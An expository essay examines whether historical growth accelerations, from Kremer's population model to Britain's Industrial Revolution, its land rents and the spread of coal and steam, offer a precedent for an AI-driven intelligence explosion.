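# Automation and economic growth in history, and what the record implies for an intelligence explosion

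## What the claim of a historical precedent says

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that begins once AI systems do the work of AI research. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

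Later writers disagree about how much acceleration an "intelligence explosion" requires. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply the term to any AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve it for the case where AI capabilities reach infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing hardware. The looser definition is more useful for a comparison with history. The strict one rules out any precedent, because no measured quantity has ever reached infinity.

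Cunningham and colleagues also dispute Good's "unquestionably". Improvements may become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and research may have to wait for data or hardware that a cleverer designer cannot produce. There is still little direct evidence on whether AI research can overcome these obstacles, so both sides of the debate turn to the Industrial Revolution, electrification and computing.

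AI research could accelerate without the whole economy accelerating with it, although people who expect the first often expect the second too. AI systems might become very good at the narrow tasks that improve AI while improving much less at the broader range of work that makes up an economy. The historical evidence therefore has to be assessed separately for each kind of acceleration.

### Growth rates, levels and productivity

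Economic growth compounds, so a small difference in the growth rate becomes a large difference in income over time. At 2% a year, an economy doubles in about 35 years, and an income of $50,000 grows to about $135,000 after 50 years. At 20% a year, the economy doubles in under four years, and the same income grows to $455 million after 50 years. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, according to Tom Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). Davidson calls growth "explosive" when it is roughly ten times as fast, at 30% a year, which doubles world output every two to three years.

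An invention can make people much richer and still leave the growth rate where it was. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by the economist Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by 19%. Spread over twenty years, that gain adds a little under one percentage point a year to growth, and afterwards growth returns to its old rate. Economists call this a level effect. A growth effect raises the rate itself, so the gap between the old path and the new one widens every year. Here, a growth acceleration means a lasting rise in the rate, though a large enough level effect can look like one for a decade or two.

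To separate technology from the mere piling up of workers and machines, economists use growth accounting:

growth of output = growth of TFP + (capital share × growth of capital) + (labour share × growth of labour)

The capital share and labour share are the fractions of income that go to owners of capital and to workers. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. If output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, and capital earns a third of income, then capital accounts for 1.33 percentage points of growth and labour for 0.67. The remaining point is TFP growth. Because TFP growth is calculated as a remainder, it includes the effects of everything from better seed to better management, and the cause of a rise can't be identified from TFP alone.

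### Automation and better machines

Automation has a narrower meaning in this literature than in ordinary speech. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks, each of which labour or capital can perform. Firms automate a task when they switch it from labour to capital, which they do once a machine becomes cheaper. A car plant that replaces its spot-welders with robots automates that task, but buying faster robots later only improves the machines that perform it. Both changes can raise output, but they affect wages and profits differently, so a claim about what automation did in the past has to distinguish them.

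The simplest model of automation, which Joseph Zeira published in 1998, shows why the labour share comes into it. Charles Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, writes the model as

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K capital, L labour and A the level of TFP. The exponent α reflects the fraction of tasks that machines perform, and it is also the capital share. In the long run output per worker grows at the growth rate of A divided by (1 − α). If TFP grows at 1.33% a year, output per worker grows at 2% when α is one third and at 2.67% when α is one half. More automation therefore means a higher capital share, a lower labour share and faster growth, all at once. Charles Jones finds this hard to reconcile with the twentieth century, which saw a great deal of automation alongside stable growth and stable shares.

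Jones and Tonetti describe a richer model, by Benjamin Jones and X. Liu, in which automation raises the capital share but better machines lower it, because automated tasks become cheaper and take up a smaller part of spending. The two effects can cancel out, so a flat labour share cannot by itself rule out automation.

### The argument from history

With these terms in hand, the case for a precedent comes down to five premises.

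1. Growth has accelerated greatly before. On the figures that Davidson uses, growth in world output first passed 0.3% a year around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.
2. Replacing a scarce input with machines caused the acceleration. An economy that depends on something it cannot readily make more of, such as farmland, slows as that input runs short. Machines that do the same job can multiply as fast as people invest in them.
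3. Automation leaves a trace in the labour share. When a machine takes over a task, the income from that task passes from the worker to the machine's owner, so records of wages and profits can help to show when automation happened and how much of it there was.
4. Output has fed back into invention before. Richer societies could support more inventors, and better tools helped to make better tools. Better computer chips, in an example from Chan and colleagues, power better tools for designing chips.
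5. AI research shares the features that mattered. Skilled researchers are scarce, AI systems can increasingly substitute for them, and each improvement in AI enlarges the supply of research labour.

If all five hold, an intelligence explosion would be a much faster version, in one field, of something economies have already gone through. For the whole economy to accelerate, better AI would also have to increase the output of everything else.

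Not every version of the argument needs all five premises. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes the long acceleration to people more than to machines. More ideas raised output, more output supported a larger population, and a larger population produced more ideas. This loop broke around 1880, when families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, and growth stopped accelerating. AI could restore the loop if more output supported more AI systems, which then produced more ideas. This version doesn't need the premises about machines and the labour share, but it depends heavily on the claims that population growth drove the earlier acceleration and that AI systems could do nearly everything the extra people did.

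Anyone who argues from the Industrial Revolution as an episode of automation has more to prove. They have to show that machines, more than rival causes such as population, trade or science, caused the rise in growth. The timing of changes in the labour share is one of the few ways to check this.

### The argument from steady growth

The opposing argument draws on the last 150 years, during which US income per person has grown at roughly 2% a year, as Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). In that time the country adopted electric light and power, the internal combustion engine, semiconductors and the internet. Several of these were general-purpose technologies, meaning that most industries used them and that they kept improving and prompted further inventions. Many also automated some research work through better instruments and equipment, according to a passage from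 Jones quoted by Conversable Economist. None visibly changed the long-run growth rate. If AI is the next technology in this line, the natural forecast is another few decades of growth at about 2%.

The usual explanation for steady growth is that production contains weak links, essential tasks that improve slowly and limit total output however fast other tasks improve. Charles Jones notes that a desktop computer now gives its owner about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. People still have to decide which matrix to invert, for example, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

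Jones does not think the record of steady growth settles the matter, and considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will raise growth rates. Slides by Jones from February 2026 also suggest that growth may have stayed steady because the great inventions kept it from slowing down. If so, computers may have had a large effect that is not visible in the growth rate because it offset something else that was pulling the rate down.

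Davidson offers another explanation for the steady growth, which is that the loop from output to people broke around 1880. If so, steady growth since then is to be expected and is little evidence about an economy in which AI has restored the loop. The two sides therefore accept much the same growth figures but disagree about which period resembles the future. The answer depends mainly on how much work AI leaves for people. Every earlier wave of automation left them with essential tasks. The record since 1870 is the right guide if AI does the same, but it contains no comparable case if AI can do nearly everything, and forecasts would then have to rely more on theory. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, find that growth models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace human labour across most or all tasks. Even given near-complete automation,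 however, they put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at only about even.

The argument from precedent requires AI to differ in some important way from electricity and computers, because growth stayed steady as they spread, and also to resemble whatever caused the earlier acceleration. Both can be true, but each new claim that AI is unlike past technology makes past technology a weaker guide to it.

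### What a precedent has to share with the new case

A past episode supports the forecast to the extent that it matches in mechanism, scale and speed.

A precedent for the mechanism needs more than a feedback loop, since most technologies arguably have one, as Cunningham and colleagues remark. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may differ in how much AI systems would contribute to their own successors. As these systems take over more research tasks, each advance in software speeds up a larger part of the research that produces the next. A close precedent would be a technology that did a large and rising share of the work of improving itself. An acceleration caused by population growth would match only if AI systems can stand in for the added people.

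The size of the historical precedent depends on how one measures a change in growth. Davidson points out that growth rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, and asks why it could not rise tenfold again, to 30%. The economist Benjamin Jones, in a review of Davidson's report, objects that the ratio is very sensitive to the starting point. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold; if it was once zero, the ratio is infinite, and nobody would infer that infinite growth comes next. The rise in percentage points, about three, depends much less on the starting point, and a rise of nearly thirty points would far exceed any on record. Jones adds that 30% growth would make people about 1,000 times richer in 25 years (exact compounding gives about 700), while US income today is only about 100 times the level at which people starve. Davidson's reply concedes part of this and proposes counting only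 growth rates that societies sustained through several doublings of world output. That excludes the arbitrarily low starting points, but the ratio still depends on poor data about the distant past.

Speed is the hardest of the three to match. Charles Jones estimates that electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy. An intelligence explosion would take months or a few years, because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas new hardware has to be manufactured first. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have validated the relevant growth models only against rates of a few percent a year. Even if a past episode had the right mechanism, applying it to an intelligence explosion would require extrapolating to much faster change.

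If the precedent failed on any of these counts, the forecast would be weaker but not refuted. In reply to Benjamin Jones, who thinks 30% growth very unlikely, Davidson imagines two economists in 1600 discussing whether growth could ever reach 3%. One wrongly dismisses the idea, because growth had never risen by more than a fraction of a point and an economy that doubled every 25 years would have seemed absurd. The story is a fair answer to someone who refuses to consider 30% at all, and Davidson claims little more for it. But it relies on hindsight, and someone who used the same reasoning in 1910 to predict another tenfold rise would so far have been wrong.

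## Growth accelerations over the long run

The first premise of the argument from history is that growth has accelerated greatly before. This premise depends on estimates that go back thousands of years. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) uses estimates of world population that start a million years ago. By these estimates, about 4 million people lived in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1, 425 million in 1500, 1.6 billion in 1900 and 5.3 billion in 1990. Population grew by about 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, by 0.073% a year from then until 1600, and by about 2% a year in the 1960s.

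World output followed a similar path. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) estimates that it rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings perhaps took millennia.

Most figures for long-run growth are later estimates rather than measurements made at the time. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who could use Roman and Chinese censuses for later periods but had only archaeological and anthropological evidence before 200 BC. They wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Other long population series exist, but they mostly copy or adjust one another, so their agreement adds little evidence that the figures are accurate.

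The output figures are weaker still, because before 1500 they are largely rescaled population figures. For 10,000 BC, Roodman multiplies population by $400 a head, a conventional figure for bare subsistence. Economic historians have estimated income for only a few dates between then and 1500, and he fills the gaps by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income per person falling slightly across the fourteenth century, when the Black Death struck, although historians think that the survivors in Europe grew richer.

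Roodman takes his error ranges from a database built for climate modelling: 5% either way in 1900, 25% in 1700, 75% in AD 1 and 100% in 10,000 BC. An error well inside these ranges can reverse the trend. On Kremer's figures, annual population growth rose from 0.037% before AD 1 to 0.061% between AD 1 and 1500. If 255 million people were alive in AD 1 instead of 170 million, growth fell from 0.042% to 0.034%.

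The overall increase in the growth rate is much more certain. Even at 0.5% a year, a population of 4 million would have reached 425 million in under a thousand years, so growth must have been far slower than that for most of the time before 1500. The early data cannot show whether growth sped up gradually over ten thousand years or stayed slow until a few centuries ago.

### People, ideas and the hyperbolic curve

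Kremer argues that growth sped up gradually because people produced ideas that made it possible to feed more people, who then produced more ideas. An invention takes the same work to make whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people make twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them all.

The other half of the loop comes from Thomas Malthus. When technology improved, incomes rose above subsistence and population grew, until the larger population brought income back to its old level. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) state the central hypothesis that better technology before the industrial era eventually made populations larger but not significantly richer.

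With the amount of land fixed, Kremer's model has output equal to

Y = A P^γ

where A is the level of technology, P is population, and γ is less than one because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per person is A P^(γ−1). For income to stay at subsistence, population has to grow 1/(1 − γ) times as fast as technology. If γ is two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Ideas arrive in proportion to the number of people:

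growth rate of A = g P

where g is research productivity per person. Combining the two gives

growth rate of P = c P, where c = g/(1 − γ)

Under exponential growth the growth rate would be constant. In this model it rises with population, so dP/dt = cP². Starting from a population P₀, the solution is

P(t) = 1/(1/P₀ − ct)

The denominator falls steadily to zero at t = 1/(cP₀), when population becomes infinite. This growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises as a power of size and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

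A population of P takes 1/(2cP) years to double, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In Kremer's main regression, each extra billion people goes with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth. If we round that to 0.5, a population of P billion doubles in 100/P years. The table compares this rule with dates interpolated from Kremer's population figures. The last row also uses DeLong's (1998) figure of 6 billion for the late 1990s.

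| Population | Doubling time under the rule | Doubling time in the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 million | 1,000 years | about 1,100 years |
| 200 to 400 million | 500 years | about 870 years |
| 400 to 800 million | 250 years | about 300 years |
| 800 million to 1.6 billion | 125 years | about 125 years |
| 1.6 to 3.2 billion | 62 years | about 65 years |
| 3.2 to 6.4 billion | 31 years | more than 35 years |

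The match is good for such a simple rule, but it hides a long delay. The world had 100 million people in 500 BC. From then on, the doubling times in the middle column add up to only 2,000 years, so population would have become infinite in about AD 1500. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death account for part of the lag. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve and, evidently as a joke, dated infinite population to Friday 13 November 2026.

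Kremer also tests the theory by comparing regions instead of periods. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If more people make more inventions, the larger landmasses should have developed better technology and denser populations, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that the probability of the five ranking in this order by chance is 1 in 120.

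That is better evidence than the early world totals, but there are only five landmasses, and a larger one also offers more plants and animals to domesticate. The model also matches the ranking of population densities better than the densities themselves. It reaches the Old World's density by 1500 only if c is about six times the value from Kremer's regression, and with that c it gives the Americas only about a sixth of their estimated density.

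### Why the loop broke

Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that world population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved. Kremer's full model allows for this slowdown. Families can have only so many children, so once technology improves fast enough, population can't keep up and income per person starts to rise. At first, higher income speeds up population growth, mainly because fewer people die young. Beyond a certain income, births fall because parents' time, especially women's, is worth more in wages and because parents invest more in each child's education.

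This change, the demographic transition, broke the loop. Richer societies still produced more ideas, but they no longer turned extra output into extra people. To show what happens to growth afterwards, Kremer takes a more general equation for ideas from Charles Jones:

dA/dt = g P^ψ A^φ

The exponent ψ measures how much adding people increases research. When φ is below one, each further percentage gain in technology takes more effort than the last. If population grows at a constant rate n, technology growth settles at ψn/(1 − φ). In Kremer's example, ψ is 1.2 and φ is 0.4, so population growth of 1% a year gives technological growth of 2% a year. If output instead feeds back into population, the same values produce hyperbolic growth.

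One model can therefore account for both the long acceleration and the steady growth since, and Davidson relies on this result. But Kremer chose the two exponents to reproduce both patterns, so the fit shows only that the explanation is consistent.

Roodman points out that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same pace. If population growth determined how fast technology improved, income growth should have slowed a great deal. The explanation can still hold if ideas from abroad, or a rising share of people in research, made up the difference, but then population alone doesn't explain the steady growth.

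If the demographic account is right, we should not expect growth to accelerate again by itself. Something would have to replace the missing people, which is why Davidson's argument depends on AI as labour that can multiply as population once did.

### A series of exponential eras

The economist Robin Hanson interprets much the same data differently. In his account, growth was roughly exponential for very long periods, separated by a few abrupt transitions. Hanson (2000) modelled world output over two million years as a sum of exponential terms. In such a sum, a small part of the economy that grows much faster than the rest has no visible effect for a long time, then quickly comes to dominate the total. Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives approximate figures for three human eras.

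| Era | Doubling time | Number of doublings | Speed relative to the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | 9 | |
| Farming | 900 years | 7 | about 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 10 by 2008 | about 60 times |

The foraging figures are for population and the industrial ones are for output. The transition to farming took a few millennia and the transition to industry took a few centuries, each less than one doubling time in the era it ended.

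Hanson's ratios imply that another transition of the same kind would make growth 60 to 250 times as fast as today's, doubling the world economy in three weeks to three months. The article says a week to a month, which is faster than its own ratios imply. Hanson's estimate of when the transition would happen depends on which eras are counted. Going by the farming and foraging eras, it was already overdue in 2008. A comparison with an earlier era of animal brain growth, which lasted 16 doublings, puts it at around 2075.

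Unlike Kremer's, this reading explains why growth has been fairly steady since about 1950, because it treats steady growth as normal within an era. But it lacks a mechanism. Roodman objects that a sum of exponentials, taken literally, means that the beginnings of farming, industry and every later revolution already existed two million years ago and merely took different lengths of time to become visible. Hanson's evidence also isn't independent of Kremer's. His output series comes from DeLong, who used the same atlas as Kremer for population from 10,000 BC and estimated early incomes from a relationship between income and population growth observed mainly between 1850 and 1950.

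### Adding chance to the curve

Roodman tested how well a single accelerating trend fits if history also contains random shocks. In simplified form, his model is

growth rate of output = s × (output)^B + a constant + random shocks

When B is zero, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. When B is one, the growth rate rises in proportion to output, as it does with population in Kremer's simple model. With any B above zero, output reaches infinity at a finite date if nothing interrupts its growth. A shock also affects later growth, because a smaller economy grows more slowly. Using output data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so a doubling of output raises this part of the growth rate by about 46%.

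He then ran the fitted model thousands of times to produce alternative histories. Half of those that start in 10,000 BC reach infinite output by 1527. Half of those that start from actual output in 2019 reach it by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

That last figure depends on the model being correct, and the date is less certain than its margin of error suggests. Adding three very early observations moves it to 2041, and using annual data after 1950 as well moves it to 2060. When Roodman stopped the series in 2000, the median date was 2031, so including nineteen more years of ordinary growth delayed the median date by sixteen years. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) estimated 2052, give or take ten years, but its output data also came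 from DeLong, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

For each date, Roodman fitted the model only to earlier data and compared actual output with the simulated range. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile. Since 1960, output has generally been low in the simulated range. Three high results in a row suggest that nineteenth-century growth broke with the earlier trend, and the run of low ones suggests that the trend has since stopped or paused. A plot in AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends* (2020) puts the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on trend, but the research group calls its analysis very crude and says it has no considered view.

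Roodman does not expect infinite output, because inventions take time to spread and energy and natural resources are limited. When he adds to his model a stock of resources that production uses up, output shoots upward and then collapses. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that a large rise or fall is possible.

Whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date also depends on the choice of equation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that if the growth rate rises with the logarithm of size instead of a power of it, growth is still faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Estimates as rough as those for the distant past could hardly distinguish between the two equations, so even a real long-run acceleration would not establish that growth was heading for infinity at a finite date.

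### A long trend or a single change

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, doubts there was a long trend at all. He traces Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also finds that the result depends on the method and the dates. Using population data only up to 1700, he estimates that the exponent Roodman calls B lies between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so the data are compatible with both plain exponential growth and many hyperbolic curves.

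Garfinkel leans towards a different explanation, in which growth was slow for millennia and then went through a single phase change in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. He notes that most prominent economic historians favour some version of this view. Growth in farming societies came largely from new crops, cleared land and wider markets, and much less from the stream of inventions in Kremer's model. The Industrial Revolution was also very local. China had about thirty times Britain's population and a similar level of technology, yet made little technical progress at the time. Factors other than population can also hold back growth in modern economies. For much of its history, South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea.

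Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that discarding the bad data leaves the question open and does not favour a single change. He accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show an acceleration, but the more reliable figures after 1500 do show one. He argues that a series of three exponentials fits these later figures badly, even though it has more parameters. Garfinkel answered that growth would also rise throughout a phase change lasting several centuries. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also gave population a one-time boost in those years.

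Roodman replied that Garfinkel spent much of his essay testing Kremer's claim that the growth rate rose in strict proportion to size. Any positive exponent on size is enough for a runaway curve. Garfinkel accepted the criticism, and Roodman said he was open to growth having accelerated in episodes.

A sudden rise in living standards is consistent with both explanations. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) describes a growth model in which average living standards barely change for thousands of years while technology and population grow, then rise steeply in less than two centuries. Kremer's theory has more difficulty explaining why the Industrial Revolution was local. Ideas can spread from anywhere, so a country's own population need not determine how rich it is, but if inventions depend on the number of inventors, many should still come from where most people lived. Chance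 could explain the exception if it played a large enough role.

Garfinkel ended the exchange by calling the two accounts at least comparably plausible, which seems fair given the available data. Which account is right matters for forecasts, because if growth normally accelerated for ten thousand years, the steady growth of recent decades is the exception and may end. A rise that happened once, for reasons particular to that period, would give no reason to expect another.

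### What two or three transitions can support

Even if Hanson's eras are real, there were only two transitions between them, so a forecast of another depends heavily on whether one counts doublings of the economy or years. The economy doubled about 26 times across his three eras, or 13 times per transition. At that rate, an economy that doubles four more times by 2100 has roughly a 27% chance of another transition. If one counts years instead, two transitions in two million years imply a chance of about 1 in 10,000 per century.

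Christiano argues for counting by doublings, because change of every kind happens faster in a faster-growing economy. That seems the better choice, since the farming era was much shorter than the foraging era, but the evidence for it comes from the same two transitions. Counting farming and industry as jumps, but not writing or the printing press, is also a judgment made with hindsight.

Garfinkel thinks that someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice should consider at least one more jump, at some unspecified time, more likely than not. Christiano sums up the historical evidence for a coming acceleration as "maybe, maybe not". Both are reasons to reject the view that growth of 2% or 3% a year must continue because it has continued for a long time. Neither shows what would cause a jump or when it would come.

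Hanson is more sceptical about causes than his forecast suggests. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* he extends the count to perhaps five transitions by including early changes in the growth of genomes and animal brains. He supposes that each began when something unblocked a feedback loop. But feedback loops are common. Denser cities produce more innovation, for example, which makes denser cities possible. Thousands of factors affect growth, so there could be millions of such loops, and almost none has caused a jump in the growth rate.

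Hanson applies this reasoning to the intelligence explosion. He treats the possibility that more intelligent systems could design still more intelligent ones as one candidate among thousands, and asks for strong additional reasons to single it out. He thinks the next jump is more likely to come from machines that replace almost all human workers and that factories can produce in large numbers. His objection would be much weaker if the loops behind the earlier jumps had a common feature that AI research shares and city-building lacks. Of the transitions he lists, only the Industrial Revolution is recent enough to have left records of wages, prices and production that researchers could search for such a feature.

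## The Industrial Revolution and the release from land

Britain industrialised first, and the records of its growth are far better than those of any earlier acceleration. It is therefore the best test of the second premise in the argument from history, that growth sped up because machines replaced a scarce input. The records support part of this premise. Production came to depend much less on land, but coal contributed at least as much to this change as machines did, and the change took about a century.

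### How fast Britain grew

In 1962 the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per worker grew by 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830, several times as fast as in the late eighteenth century, which suggested a sudden take-off. Twenty years later, in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, Harley calculated that industry had grown about a third more slowly than historians had believed. Since the level of output at the end of the period was unchanged, slower growth meant that industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century had been nearly twice as high as historians had assumed.

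*The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2019) traces the main error to the price index that Deane and Cole used to turn money incomes into real output. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues have since estimated output directly and find slightly slower growth in the early nineteenth century than Crafts and Harley did. The table gives the current estimates, in percent a year.

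| Period | Output | Output per hour worked | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.85 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 1.11 | 0.46 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.38 | 2.06 | 1.34 |
| 1873–1913 | 1.86 | 1.06 | 0.68 |

Output growth more than tripled, but this took roughly a century. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) rose even later. Older growth accounts based on Deane and Cole's work put TFP growth at 1.3% a year between 1801 and 1830, but current estimates for the same period put it at 0.19%. Most output growth before 1830 came from more hours of work and more capital.

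Crafts acknowledges that the figures for working hours are weak, and one rival series implies that output per hour fell between 1760 and 1800. The general picture has held up better. Crafts revisited it in 2014 with new evidence on employment and found that industrial productivity grew faster than he and Harley had thought, but still more slowly than earlier writers had claimed.

Even this slow growth broke with the past, because population was rising so fast. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, cites estimates that the pre-industrial economy could absorb population growth of just under 0.5% a year without a fall in real wages. Between 1770 and 1820 the population grew by 1.13% a year. In the pre-industrial economy, that growth would have cut real wages by about 25%, but they rose by about 12%. Population growth had once lowered wages because more people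 had to share the same land, so something had weakened the link between land and output.

### What land rents reveal

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, use the link between population and wages to estimate productivity in England from 1250 to 1870. Their main data are ten-year averages of population and of the real wages of unskilled building workers, two of the best-recorded economic series for so long a period. In the simplest version of their model, the wage is

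W = (1 − α) A (Z/L)^α

where W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is land, L is labour, and α measures how much output depends on land. As in Kremer's model, the wage falls when more workers share the same land.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate α from the Black Death, which killed people but left the land intact. They compare the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 capped wages. This gives an α of 0.70, so a 10% fall in population raises wages by nearly 8%. They then count any change in wages that population does not explain as a change in productivity.

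Between 1300 and 1450, England's population halved and real wages rose. By 1600 the population had recovered and wages had fallen again. In 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which implies no productivity growth in between. After that, wages and population rose together.

The full model adds capital and lets population respond to income. Its estimates of productivity growth are zero before 1600, 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. The last two rates are about 0.2% and 0.5% a year, fairly close to those Crafts obtains from output data. The starting date is less certain, since the simple model gives a probability of only 60% that growth began before 1640. The results also don't rule out the long, slow acceleration that Kremer proposed. His population figures imply productivity growth of about 0.4% per decade between 1200 and 1500, which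 is within the margin of error around zero.

Good data on rents and capital begin in 1760, and from then on the model lets α change. It assumes that landowners can charge what their land adds to production, which makes total rent equal to α times output. With a constant α, rents would have risen as fast as output. Population and capital grew very quickly after 1760 while rents rose only modestly, so α must have fallen. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it fell from 0.54 before industrialisation to 0.29 in 1860. (The starting value is below 0.70 because the full model counts capital separately.)

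When α is lower, an economy with fixed land gains more from adding labour and capital. Doubling both would have raised output by 38% at the pre-industrial value of α and by 64% at the 1860 value. If α had stayed constant, productivity would have had to grow by 16% per decade after 1800 to explain the rise in wages in the model, compared with 5% when α falls. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore attribute much of the acceleration in output to the shrinking role of land.

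The direction of this change is better established than its size. In the basic form of such a model, land's exponent equals its share of income. But Crafts puts landowners' share of national income at 21.8% in 1770 and 8.5% in 1860, far below the exponents of 0.54 and 0.29. Bouscasse and colleagues note that land's income share will be lower than its exponent if land and labour are poor substitutes, but with the elasticity they use as an example, an exponent of 0.54 would still imply an income share of about 36%.

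The model's exponent on labour fits the record no better. It rises from 0.23 to 0.36, whereas workers received about 60% of income in both 1770 and 1860. A rise in this exponent allows wages to grow without any growth in productivity. The rise accounts for part of the gap between 16% and 5%, but the recorded income shares do not support it.

The estimated effect of the release from land on growth depends heavily on the starting value of α. As a rough calculation, suppose that labour and capital each grow by 2% a year while land is fixed. A fall in α from 0.54 to 0.29 then raises annual output growth by half a percentage point, while a fall from 0.218 to 0.085 raises it by about a quarter of a point. Actual output growth rose by about 1.5 points between the 1770s and the 1860s. The release from land was probably an important cause of this acceleration, but its direct effect was too small on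 either set of figures to account for all of it.

### Coal came before steam

Flat rents show that land mattered less, but not what replaced it. The usual explanation is coal, but the model does not include fuel, so its estimates do not test it.

Before people burned fossil fuels, nearly all their energy came from plants. Firewood needed forests, draft animals needed fodder, and workers needed food. To get more heat or motion, people had to find more land or use their land better. Coal came from underground, so mining it took up very little land. The table shows energy use in England and Wales in petajoules a year, using estimates by the historian E. A. Wrigley that Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce.

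| Source | 1560 | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and draught animals | 36.0 | 60.1 | 63.3 | 76.1 | 117.9 |
| Firewood | 21.5 | 22.5 | 22.6 | 18.5 | 2.2 |
| Wind and water | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 13.8 | 26.1 |
| Coal | 6.9 | 84.0 | 140.8 | 408.7 | 1,689.1 |
| Coal's share of all energy | 11% | 50% | 61% | 79% | 92% |

Replacing the energy from coal in 1850 with wood would have required about 75 times as much firewood as the country burned in 1700, which its forests clearly could not have supplied. Firewood was the only energy source that coal replaced outright. People and animals supplied more energy in 1850 than ever before, so coal mainly let the economy grow beyond what its land could have supported.

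Coal's share of all energy rose from about a tenth in 1560 to half by 1700, more than a decade before Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine. People burned the coal for heat in homes, kilns and furnaces. Much of this switch took place when measured productivity first began to grow. Because Bouscasse and colleagues' model keeps α constant until the 1760s, it would count any earlier release from land as productivity growth. Part of the growth they find after 1600 may therefore have the same cause as the later acceleration.

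The steam engine let coal do the work of muscles as well as provide heat, but engines spread slowly. Crafts reports in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003) that Britain had about 35,000 horsepower of steam and 120,000 of water power in 1800. In 1830 each provided 160,000 horsepower, and steam engines made up only 1.5% of the capital stock. By 1870 steam had reached about two million horsepower.

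Crafts measures how much steam power added to growth in output per worker as the sum of two parts. The first is the growth of steam power per worker multiplied by steam engines' share of national income. Between 1800 and 1830, steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year and the engines' share of income was 0.4%, so this part was about 0.02 percentage points a year. The second is the saving to the economy as steam power became cheaper, which was roughly zero over the same period. In later figures that include railways, Crafts puts the total contribution at 0.01 percentage points a year before 1800, 0.02 from 1800 to 1830, 0.20 from 1830 to 1850 and 0.41 from 1850 to 1870.

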